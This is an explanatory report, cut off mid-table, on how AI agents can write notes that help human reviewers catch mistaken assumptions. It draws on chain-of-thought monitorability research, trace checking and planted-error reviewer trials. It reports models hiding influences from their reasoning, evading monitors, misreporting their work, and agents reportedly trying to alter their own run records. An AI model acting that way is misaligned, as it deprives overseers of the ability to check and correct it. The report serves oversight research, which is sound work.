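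Ten of the 30 agents showed their reasoning and a detailed trace of their actions. Six showed a summary of their reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. Twelve had no usage monitoring or only told users when they reached a usage limit. Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers of many business platforms could monitor individual runs, so some platforms may offer more monitoring than their documentation suggests.

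Users' control over running agents also varied. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and five offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to step in once a task had started. Some command-line agents asked for confirmation before they edited files or ran commands, while some browser agents asked only before risky steps such as payments.

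Deleting customer accounts is risky too, but an approval prompt might not tell the manager how the agent defined "inactive." Visible reasoning might not either, since an agent that never noticed it was choosing a definition won't mention it. If a product shows only a summary of the trace, the team can have the agent attach the search it ran and the resulting list as separate files, so that billing still gets the list it needs.

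### How this compares with handoffs

Research on agents and research on handoffs both favour a short, selective report, with more detail available if the reader needs it. The physicians in the Geneva simulation could have passed on more of the important information in fewer words. The convoy experiment also suggests that even a few extra words can do harm when the reader doesn't know how to use them.

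Both also support including predictions. Level 3 of the transparency model is similar to the contingency plans in I-PASS. Chang and colleagues found that advice about what might happen got across much more often than plain facts. The 2018 review describes a study of a robot that carried supplies for soldiers, in which predictions helped people understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate what it would do. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit, which is another reason not to attach a confidence score to everything.

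The two fields differ more on conclusions. The Basel trial could show that a wrong diagnosis misleads people because one group heard no diagnosis. Every participant in the convoy experiments saw the agent's recommendation, so those experiments can't show whether people would have decided better without it. A reason can help people reject bad advice they have already seen, but asking for their own answer before showing them the advice may be safer.

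Doctors can't hand over a complete record of how they reached a decision, but an agent's trace can record every query it ran, though its written reasoning may not be true. Reviewers can then look up details later, but they may not do so. Over ten tasks, MUSE users moved the slider that sets the level of detail 162 times, but they asked only seven questions about the agent's steps and ran only five checks. Anything the reviewer must see should therefore be in the note itself rather than behind a link.

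### What to show the manager

For the account deletion, the agent could add its working to the note like this:

| Material | Where it goes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | One line in the note, with vague words defined | "Find accounts with no login in the past 12 months, have billing check the list, then delete." |
| Reason | Beside the assumption it supports, if it helps the reader check that assumption | "I used login dates because I can't open the billing system." |
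| Confidence | In words, only where the agent lacks evidence | "I'm not sure that's what you meant." |
| Trace | Behind a link from each assumption to the step that used it | The line of the query that filters accounts by last login |

This gives the manager only a sentence or two more to read. A programmer might want the query in the note itself, while someone in billing needs only the question and the list of accounts.

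The link takes a few seconds to open and saves the manager from searching the trace. But it only lets the manager confirm that the agent filtered the accounts as it said. The query would look the same if all 4,180 customers had left, so the question for billing still has to come first.

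## Whether the note matches what the agent did

An assumption note is the agent's own report of its work, and it can be wrong. The agent in the account example could write "Seen: the login dates of all 4,180 accounts" after opening only the first page of results. The manager would have no reason to doubt this, and a clear layout would make the false statement easier to believe.

A team can test the note by comparing it with the agent's chain of thought or trace, or by questioning the agent afterwards. The trace is usually the best of these for checking what the agent did. Models often don't write down what determined their choices, and the newest ones write down less than earlier ones did.

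### Legibility, coverage and faithfulness

Reasoning that looks clear can still fail a reviewer in different ways. Legibility is how easily a person can follow it. Coverage is whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Faithfulness is how far it reflects what actually determined the model's behaviour. Suppose the agent in the example writes this before it searches the database:

> The manager wants inactive accounts gone before the billing run. I'll search for them and export the list.

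Anybody can follow that, but nobody could get from it to 4,180 accounts, because the 12-month rule is missing. It is legible and has poor coverage. The agent might instead write:

> open accts; last_login < T-365d or null; export; n = 4180

This includes the rule, so its coverage is much better, but most managers couldn't read it. Another version seems to solve both problems:

> I'll use 12 months without a login, because that is the usual standard for customer accounts.

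But suppose the agent really took the 12 months from a comment in an old script, and would have used 6 months if the comment had given that figure. The stated reason is then unfaithful. The manager might accept a "usual standard" but would want to know who wrote the old script and why.

#### Grading legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores the legibility and coverage of a chain of thought from 0 to 4. A legibility score of 0 means the text is gibberish or in a different language from the user's, and 4 means the user can follow everything without help. A coverage score of 0 means none of the necessary steps are there, 3 means most are, and 4 means all are. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro assigns the scores.

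The legibility and coverage scores are independent, so reasoning in a language the user can't read scores 0 for legibility but can still score 4 for coverage. Wrong turns and long-windedness don't lower either score if the key steps are present and readable.

The researchers tested the grader on good reasoning that they had damaged by rewriting it in an invented language, encoding it, or deleting paragraphs or an important step. The relevant score dropped each time. They then graded five reasoning models on hard benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. The models averaged 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. A different grader gave similar results.

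These scores are reassuring about exam questions, but they are weak evidence about assumptions. Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers, and only on tasks hard enough that a model should need to write out its reasoning. They point out that on an easy task, the written reasoning may be a justification that played no part in producing the answer. Choosing a meaning for "inactive" is an easy step, and in the example it leads to a wrong result, so their method would exclude it for both reasons. Even if it were included, a model could get full marks for coverage by stating the 12-month rule, whether or not it had considered any other rule.

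#### Testing faithfulness

Nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning, so researchers can't measure faithfulness directly. Instead, they change something and see whether the behaviour and the written reasoning change too. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning of Claude models short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers add a mistake to an important step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. In the account example, a tester could change "12 months" to "6 months" in the agent's reasoning just before it writes its query. If the query still uses 12 months, that sentence did not determine the cut-off.

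Testers can also plant a hint, such as a suggested answer. They give a model the same task with and without the hint, and when the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues used this design at Anthropic in 2025 to study hints that models use but do not mention.

Here is how the arithmetic would work with the old script, using invented numbers. A tester changes the comment so that it defines "inactive" as 6 months. Before the change, 5 of 100 runs use 6 months. Afterwards 70 of 100 do, and the agent mentions the comment in 20 of those. The share of runs in which the comment determined the cut-off without a mention is then at least

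70% − 5% − 20% = 45%

Small differences between the two sets of runs can be noise, because a model may choose differently each time. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI released a way to make such estimates less sensitive to noise, along with most of the datasets from the company's tests.

A hint test can find only influences that the tester thought to plant. A tester who had never heard of the invoice customers wouldn't design a test around them. *Lie to Me* also notes that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. A team therefore can't conclude much about an agent that deletes accounts from a good result on exam questions.

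#### OpenAI's monitorability tests

Researchers can sidestep faithfulness by asking what a reader can learn from the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is itself a language model. OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 environments, using three designs:

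- Intervention: change something in the agent's surroundings, such as by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
- Process: use a problem with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome property: test whether the monitor can predict a measurable fact about the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

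The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores the monitor like this:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 60% of the runs in which the agent used a hint and clears 90% of the others scores 0.54. One that flags every run scores 0, because it clears none of the runs in which the agent didn't use a hint.

Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs, and longer reasoning helped. The main exception was a task about sycophancy, where the reasoning gave the monitor very little evidence. An agent that chose a definition to please the manager might be similarly hard to catch.

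Most lines in an assumption note can still be checked against the trace instead of the chain of thought, because they are about what the agent did, which the trace records directly. OpenAI's monitors, by contrast, often had to work out why an agent behaved as it did, and actions alone are a poor guide to that. The monitors also knew what they were looking for, whereas a manager has to find an assumption that nobody has pointed out.

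### Newer models write less down

In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Its November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026), gives a less optimistic picture. It examines how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write out.

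Models get better at unwritten reasoning as their base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to their architecture. A model can gain more control over its written reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its results, or through training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be better at unwritten reasoning.

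The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a similar trend in models it tested before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

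A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes AISI's tests of how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, though they had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

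OpenAI says that its model Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was not intentional (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on Astra, in which OpenAI acknowledges that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

A reviewer can therefore infer very little when the agent's reasoning doesn't mention an assumption. A person can decide what "inactive" means in a few seconds, and a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of maths without notes has no obvious need to write out such a small decision. The comparison is loose, because a maths problem has a right answer and a vague word may not.

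The reasoning an agent does write down is still worth reading. If the agent writes "some customers may pay without logging in" there but leaves it out of the note, the reviewer has found a serious omission. AISI also considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that takes long reasoning to carry out, though choosing a definition doesn't take long reasoning.

A team can recover some of the written reasoning by using a smaller model and having it reason for longer. OpenAI's 2025 experiments suggest that such a model can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a "monitorability tax". It may be worthwhile for high-stakes jobs, though the longer reasoning might still omit the one small choice that matters.

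### Why an unwritten assumption can't be recovered

Suppose the agent writes only, "I'll use 12 months without a login." It may never have thought of customers who buy without logging in. Or it may have thought of them and decided, without writing this down, that the company had none. The Bayes' rule calculation used earlier for checks also applies to reading:

odds that it never thought of them, after reading = odds before × P(sentence if it never did) / P(sentence if it did)

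If the agent would write the same sentence equally often whether or not it did the work described, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the sentence doesn't change the odds that the work was done. A more careful reader or a stronger monitor model would do no better, because neither can tell the two cases apart from the text.

Somebody in billing might read the same sentence and immediately think of the invoice customers. But that idea would come from their own knowledge of the business and wouldn't show what the agent was thinking.

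The trace can show some of what the reasoning leaves out, such as the 12-month cut-off in the query, but not why the agent chose that cut-off or a possibility the agent never considered.

No check can find a doubt in the record that the agent never had, which limits what checks can do about gaps the agent didn't notice. Such gaps were common in the tests by Wen and colleagues. A team can, however, make the agent look for gaps before it acts.

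### Asking the agent afterwards

A doctor who has a question about a handoff can phone the colleague who wrote it. The colleague may remember something they left out, such as a test they meant to order, or admit that they never checked. People invent reasons after the fact too, but the colleague was at the bedside and can often recall more than the handoff contains.

If the manager asks an agent "Why 12 months?", the agent produces an answer that fits the conversation so far. It might say that 12 months is a common standard. That may be the real reason, or it may be a reconstruction based on what a sensible agent would have thought. In a new session, the agent may have only the saved record to go on, which the manager could also read.

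In its 2025 study, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" after they had answered. The models could still see the original question, their reasoning and their answer. Across four of OpenAI's reasoning models, the follow-up questions generally helped the monitor, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. But they helped less when the monitor saw only the new answer than when it could also read the reasoning behind it. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in their answers to the user. These results are preliminary and come from a small number of questions, but they are discouraging for a manager, who often sees only the answer.

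#### Training models to report honestly

OpenAI's work on "confessions", also from December 2025, is meant to make these reports more honest. After finishing a task, the model writes a separate report on its conduct, and the training rewards that report only for honesty. The model doesn't lose the reward for the task by admitting that it took a shortcut.

Training for honesty could help with assumptions that the agent knows about. Zhao and colleagues found that agents often saw a second matching record and didn't tell the user, and a separate report would give them another chance to mention it. An agent might also admit that it read only the first page of results. But the training doesn't give an agent information that it lacks. If the agent never noticed that "inactive" could have another meaning, it could honestly report that the instruction was clear.

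*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a training method meant to make the chain of thought more informative about the model's output. The method should improve the least informative reasoning as well as the average, preserve the model's useful abilities, and avoid teaching the model to write reasoning that only looks informative. Partly for this last reason, the model gets no direct feedback from a monitor during training, so it has no particular monitor to learn to satisfy.

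A team that trains or instructs an agent to write better notes should take similar care. An agent that is rewarded whenever a manager approves its work quickly may learn to write notes that discourage questions.

#### Questions with checkable answers

The manager could ask, "How many accounts would be on the list if you used 24 months?" instead of "Why 12 months?" The agent has to run another query to answer, and the trace will show whether it did. The answer also helps the manager see how much the list depends on the cut-off.

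A team can also repeat an agent's job with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a doctor's night shift. For example, the team could rerun the search several times on a copy of the database with the old script removed. If the agent then chooses a cut-off other than 12 months in most runs, the script was probably the source of that figure, whatever reason the agent gives.

### Checking written claims with software

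A person who compared every note with its trace would soon redo most of the agent's work. Software can do some of the comparison, and a large study of coding projects gives an idea of how well. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared claims in 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code. Context files are written instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. The study checked path claims, which give the location of a file or folder, and dependency rules, which restrict which parts of a program may use which other parts.

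| | Path claims | Dependency rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 41,090 | 184 |
| Flagged by the software | 2,182 (5.3%) | 51 (28%) |
| Real errors after human review | About 2.2%, estimated from a sample | 33 (18%) |

The path claims were mostly right, and developers corrected 61% of those that went out of date. The rules were much less reliable. All 33 broken rules were already broken when somebody wrote them, and nearly all stayed that way. Ghimire and Damian suggest that these rules often describe the design a team wants instead of the one it has.

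An assumption note can go wrong in the same way. An agent may write "I checked every account before adding it to the list" when it was supposed to check them and planned to, but never did. A statement such as "the list has 4,180 accounts" is more like a path claim, since it refers to one thing that software can look up.

#### How far to trust the software

Ghimire and Damian used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find the rules and restate them in a form a program could test. A person reviewed every restated rule, and an ordinary program, not the model, decided whether the code followed them. This division of labour would suit assumption notes too, because a second language model that only judged whether a note seemed accurate might be misled by the same confident wording as the manager.

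Even with this care, the software could check only 176 of the 357 sentences that contained a dependency rule, or about half. Reviewers rejected 18 of its 51 alarms, often because the restated rule didn't match the original sentence. They also examined 40 rules that had passed and found that the code broke 5 of them.

If the same share of all 129 rules that passed were really broken, there would be about 16 more broken rules, which would raise the total from 18% to roughly 27%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that a team should check some of the notes that pass a software check, as well as those that fail.

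Context files also matter because agents treat them as true. If the agent saves the agreed definition of "inactive" in a context file and the company later moves its payment records, the definition could stop working without anyone noticing. The team should have software check before each run that the tables and fields in the definition still exist, and the agent should state in the note that the definition came from the file.

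### Checking one entry against the trace

The main entry in the example note, on the meaning of "inactive", shows what a trace check can find. Suppose the trace contains the following steps:

1. The harness gives the agent access to the customer database and to no other system.
2. The agent searches for open accounts whose last login was more than 12 months ago, or whose login date is empty.
3. The database returns 4,180 accounts, and a separate count gives the same number.
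4. The agent exports the list at 10:15 a.m. on Wednesday.

The checker, a person or a program, splits the entry into separate claims and looks for a step that supports or contradicts each one.

| Claim in the note | Evidence in the trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cut-off is 12 months without a login | The date condition in the search | Matches |
| The list has 4,180 accounts | The number returned and the separate count | Matches |
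| The agent did not see payments | No step that opens payment records | Matches |
| The agent can't open the billing system | The list of systems it can use | Matches |
| The agent saw the login dates of all 4,180 accounts | The login date of each account returned | Does not match: 300 accounts have no login date |
| The agent is not sure what the manager meant | None | Can't be checked |

The agent reported that 4,180 accounts had "no login in the past 12 months." This is true of all of them, and a program that only counted the accounts would pass the claim. But the agent saw a login date for 3,880 accounts and an empty field for the other 300. Its note groups customers who stopped logging in with customers who never logged in, so a reviewer reading it would miss the difference.

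The checker can catch this more reliably by also working from the trace back to the note. They list every condition and value that the agent used but the manager did not supply, then look for each one in the note or its attached record. The rule about empty dates is on that list but isn't in the note. Checking only the note's claims would never reveal a choice that the agent left out completely.

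The agent can then correct the entry:

> Seen: the last login dates of 3,880 accounts. The other 300 have never logged in.

The corrected entry is more useful to the manager, who may wonder who those 300 customers are. Of them, 212 pay by invoice and 88 opened an account but never used it. The entry doesn't distinguish between the two groups, but it gives the manager a better reason to ask billing.

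#### Making the check practical

A program can do most of this checking in seconds, including comparing dates, counting accounts and listing the systems the agent opened. A language model can help match sentences in the note to steps in the trace. A person should review the mismatches and a sample of the notes that pass.

Reviewers need better tools for long traces. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe open-source software that places an agent's actions on a timeline, adds a language model's labels for its behaviour, and shows the reader which steps each label came from. They demonstrate it on an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. They also warn that using language models to interpret traces leaves analysts with many choices, which makes the results harder to reproduce. A team should therefore decide which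 claims to check, and what counts as a match, before it reads the trace.

The check also depends on a trace that the agent can't change. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own run records, so the harness should write the trace and store it where the agent can't edit it. The agent shouldn't write the summary that the checker uses either, because comparing a note with the agent's own summary would only show whether the agent is consistent.

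For the account deletion, the team should run the check before the manager receives the note, so the manager reads the corrected entry. The team should also keep the original version, because corrections that recur every month show which of the agent's instructions need changing.

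## Testing whether a note helps reviewers catch errors

A note can accurately record what an agent did and still not help a reviewer notice an error. To test whether notes help, a team can plant errors in an agent's work, give reviewers different notes about it, and count how many errors they find with each note. Planting the errors lets the team know how many the reviewers missed, which it can't know in ordinary work.

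### Experiments with planted errors

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how well people catch mistakes in AI work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to do with a coding agent. Two of the agent's six programs were correct, two failed an automatic check, and two passed the check but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%), even though the researchers had warned them that the check covered only basic functions.

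In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the automatic check, but in 23 cases they took only general steps, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

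PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI analyses, each with at least one flaw. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. Even so, no flaw was obvious to everyone. Five of the ten noticed that the AI tested only $1,000 when it had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200.

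In a follow-up, eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw when the explanation came in separate steps, but only four of nine did when each step also listed two alternatives. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were tiny, but these mixed results are a reason to test the wording pattern's "alternative" line before requiring it in every note.

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 90 people ten claims about online shopping data, four of them wrong. One group saw only the claims, another also saw the code, and a third saw a panel listing the steps of the analysis. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3, the groups' average ratings of the wrong claims were 1.63, 0.03 and −2.17, respectively. The panel marked every error in red, so the experiment shows that people believe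 a correct warning, but it did not test what they would do if the software missed an error.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an assumptions display in a small study. Twelve people judged eight answers from an agent running GPT-5, half of them wrong because of real mistakes by the agent. Accuracy was 73% with the agent's ordinary record and 77% with the assumptions display. The paper's figures imply that people found 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions, and that the whole difference came from two correct answers they rejected with the ordinary record. People who missed an error were also more confident with the assumptions display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

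| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of work with an error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | One third hidden, one third visible | 39% of hidden defects |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors | 4 of 18 | About 25–35% |
| Virk and Liu (first survey) | 10 business professionals | 8 of 8 | 50% for the pricing flaw |
| Law and colleagues | 90 people who work with data | 4 of 10 | Ratings only |
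| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | 12 technology employees | 4 of 8 | 54% with each display |

These rates depend heavily on the kind of error. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which doctors caught 80% to 89% of the errors planted in radiology reports, but those errors included misspellings and mix-ups of left and right. A reader can often spot such errors on the page, whereas the wrong definition of "inactive" looks fine to anyone who doesn't know about the invoice customers.

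### Setting up the trial

A team can randomly assign its reviewers to one of four groups. Everyone sees the same instructions and the same finished or proposed work, but the groups get different notes:

1. No note.
2. A free-form summary in ordinary paragraphs.
3. A structured note with the same facts as the summary.
4. The same structured note, plus a question that the reviewer has to answer in writing before approving the work.

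Each group's material differs from the previous group's in one respect, so if reviewers find more errors with the structured note than with the summary, the structure is the likely reason. The I-PASS studies could not separate the effects of the headings and the training in this way.

One group gets no note because a bad note may be worse than none. In the Basel trial, a wrong diagnosis was worse than no diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result in a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

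#### Three kinds of error

The notes in the test also have to fail in the same ways as real notes. The table shows how the team could write such notes for the account deletion.

| Kind of error | What the agent did | What the note contains |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Selected accounts by login date alone | "I took 'inactive' to mean no login in the past 12 months." |
| Omitted | The same | Nothing about the definition |
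| Wrong entry | The same | "I checked payments, and none of these customers has paid in the past 12 months." |
| No error | Selected accounts with no login and no payment | An accurate description |

The first three rows contain the same mistake because some mistakes are much harder to find than others. If the team disclosed only the easy ones, disclosure would look more useful than it is. Each reviewer should see a given mistake only once, with a randomly chosen version of the note.

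Suppose reviewers without a note find 50% of the errors. If reviewers with a structured note find 70% of the errors it discloses but only 40% of those it omits, they are probably relying on the note to tell them where to look. If they find even fewer errors where the note's entry is wrong, the difference would show how much harm false reassurance does.

#### Choosing the errors

The best errors to plant are mistakes the team's agent has made, and most of them should look like correct work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports 152 real incidents in which people failed to notice an error in time. In 114 of them, the error was in output that looked correct. These incidents involved systems with relatively little autonomy, so the share may differ for agents.

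The planted errors should also include missing steps. Virk and Liu found that people noticed faulty logic more often than something the AI had left out, and *For the record* reports the same difficulty with AI-drafted clinical notes. AI review systems seem to miss omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several such systems. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions.

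A small pilot can remove errors that everybody finds or nobody finds, since those errors can't show whether one note works better than another. It won't remove all of them; Dissanayake and colleagues ran a pilot and still ended up with the range from 8% to 75%.

#### Making the comparison fair

Reviewers will know whether they have a note, but the people who score their answers shouldn't know which reviewers had one. The team can remove references to the note from the answers and shuffle them before scoring. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) is a useful example of blind scoring. Its expert reviewers rated 40 data analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI agent had produced them or which point of view the agent had been told to adopt.

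To check their I-PASS result, Starmer and colleagues also measured harm that better handoffs should not prevent. A trial of notes can include a similar check by having everyone first review two jobs without a note. The groups should do about equally well on these jobs. If one group is already ahead, its later lead may have little to do with its notes.

Reviewers' experience can also skew the result. In the Python study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so the team should spread its experienced reviewers evenly across the groups.

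### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a team needs to know:

- Detection rate: the number of planted errors that reviewers identify, divided by the number they saw.
- False-alarm rate: the number of error-free jobs in which a reviewer reports an error, divided by the number of error-free jobs.
- Time per review: the time from opening the work to a final decision, including time spent by anyone the reviewer consults.
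- Severity-weighted misses: the loss from the errors that reviewers missed, divided by the loss from all the errors they saw.

A reviewer has identified an error only if they say what is wrong. Someone who rejects the account list because it "seems long" has stopped the deletion but hasn't found the mistake, and the agent might respond by only shortening the list. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) makes this distinction when it scores AI reviewers. It also points out that a rejection for an unexpected reason may still describe a real defect, so somebody should read those answers before counting them as false alarms.

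The trial also needs to measure false alarms, where reviewers reject correct work. Otherwise, a note that made reviewers reject everything would get a perfect score. Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely requires plenty of correct work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* had only 35 correct programs and describes its false-alarm estimates as imprecise. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 35 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

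Shorter reviews aren't always better. Participants in the Python study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But checking can take more time than the agent saves. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them.

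#### Counting the size of a mistake

The detection rate treats all errors alike, which can make the wrong note look better. The earlier ranking of assumptions put the possible losses at $20,000 for the meaning of "inactive", $8,000 for the meaning of "delete", $5,000 for advance notice, $2,000 for shared accounts and $50 for the starting date. Suppose all five assumptions were wrong:

| What the reviewer finds | Detection rate | Severity-weighted misses |
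|---|---|---|
| Everything except "inactive" | 80% | 57% |
| Only "inactive" | 20% | 43% |

The second reviewer finds a quarter as many errors but prevents more of the loss. Error counts can be misleading with real reviewers too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written code reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more of the serious ones.

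#### Why satisfaction and completeness won't do

It is much easier to ask reviewers whether they liked the note, but their answers are weak evidence of what they missed. In the Python study, participants rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to fix a hidden defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they didn't. But these ratings mainly reflected how each person's effort varied from task to task, so they are a poor way to compare groups.

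A completeness score counts how many required entries a note contains. The false statement that the agent checked payments would raise that score, and so would an accurate statement the reviewer never reads.

#### Putting the results together

The trial shows how reviewers respond to each kind of note, but its mix of errors is artificial. To estimate the effect in real work, the team also needs to know how often its agent discloses a mistaken assumption, omits it or reports it wrongly. It can estimate these shares by comparing real notes with their traces, then calculate:

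overall detection rate = *q*₁ × *D*₁ + *q*₂ × *D*₂ + *q*₃ × *D*₃

Here *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are the shares of errors that the agent discloses, omits and reports wrongly, and *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃ are the detection rates for each. Suppose reviewers with a structured note find 70%, 40% and 20% of these errors. If the agent discloses half of its errors, omits 40% and misreports 10%, reviewers will find

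0.5 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 53%

That is hardly better than the 50% reviewers would find without a note. If the agent disclosed only 40% of its errors and omitted half, the note would make no difference. The team would then gain more by improving what the agent discloses than by changing the layout again.

### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose the team wants to be able to detect a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 70%. It wants an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none. With one planted error per review, the number of reviews in each group is

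*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The two detection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7:

*n* = (1.36 + 0.57)² / 0.04 ≈ 93

This assumes that every review is independent, as if 93 different people each did one. Reviews by the same person tend to turn out alike, so each extra one adds less information. If each reviewer does *m* reviews and their results have a correlation of *ρ*, the team has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

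1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* = 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5

That gives about 140 reviews per group, or 24 reviewers doing six each, so the four groups need 96 reviewers in total. Each reviewer would also check error-free jobs. With six of these per reviewer, a 10% false-alarm rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and the team should replace it with an estimate from its pilot. Other assumptions change the number as well:

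| Change to the plan | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| The correlation is 0.3 | 39 |
| The rise is only from 50% to 60% | 97 |
| Three comparisons share the 5% false-positive risk | 32 |
| Each kind of error needs its own answer, with two per reviewer | 52 |

The last row matters because 24 reviewers who each see two disclosed errors, two omitted ones and two wrong entries do only 48 reviews of each kind. That is enough to detect a rise from 50% to about 79%, but a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. A team with groups of this size should therefore choose one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as preliminary. Comparing the summary with the structured note is a sensible choice, since many agents already write a summary.

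A small team could run the trial with 48 people by dropping the first and last groups, but it would then learn nothing about whether a note can do harm.

A trial of notes should probably also use at least a dozen different errors, because even thousands of reviews of the same two mistakes would be weak evidence about other mistakes. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared four AI code review set-ups on the same eight cases. An apparent difference in how well they found planted defects disappeared once the analysis allowed for findings from the same case being related. With so few cases, even a set-up that did better than another on five cases and worse on none would not have reached the 5% significance level, because the chance of five results all going the same way is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%.

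### When errors are rare

Errors are common in these experiments because researchers need enough of them to count. In *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of software written entirely by AI, roughly one in four or five of the AI's responses contained an error, close to the rate in the doctors' experiment. But only about 6% of the checkable facts were wrong. A manager who reads one note a week may go months without seeing a serious mistake.

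People get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that observers miss more signals when signals are rare and they have to watch for a long time. This is partly because their attention lapses. Hall told American Banker that people who check a system every day and never find a problem will stop concentrating.

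Attention isn't the whole explanation, though. A reviewer who expects few errors also needs stronger evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory treats this as a threshold, separate from the ability to tell good work from bad. Suppose wrong work looks more suspicious than correct work by an average of 1.5 standard deviations, and the reviewer sets the threshold so as to make as few mistakes as possible overall:

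| Share of work with an error | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
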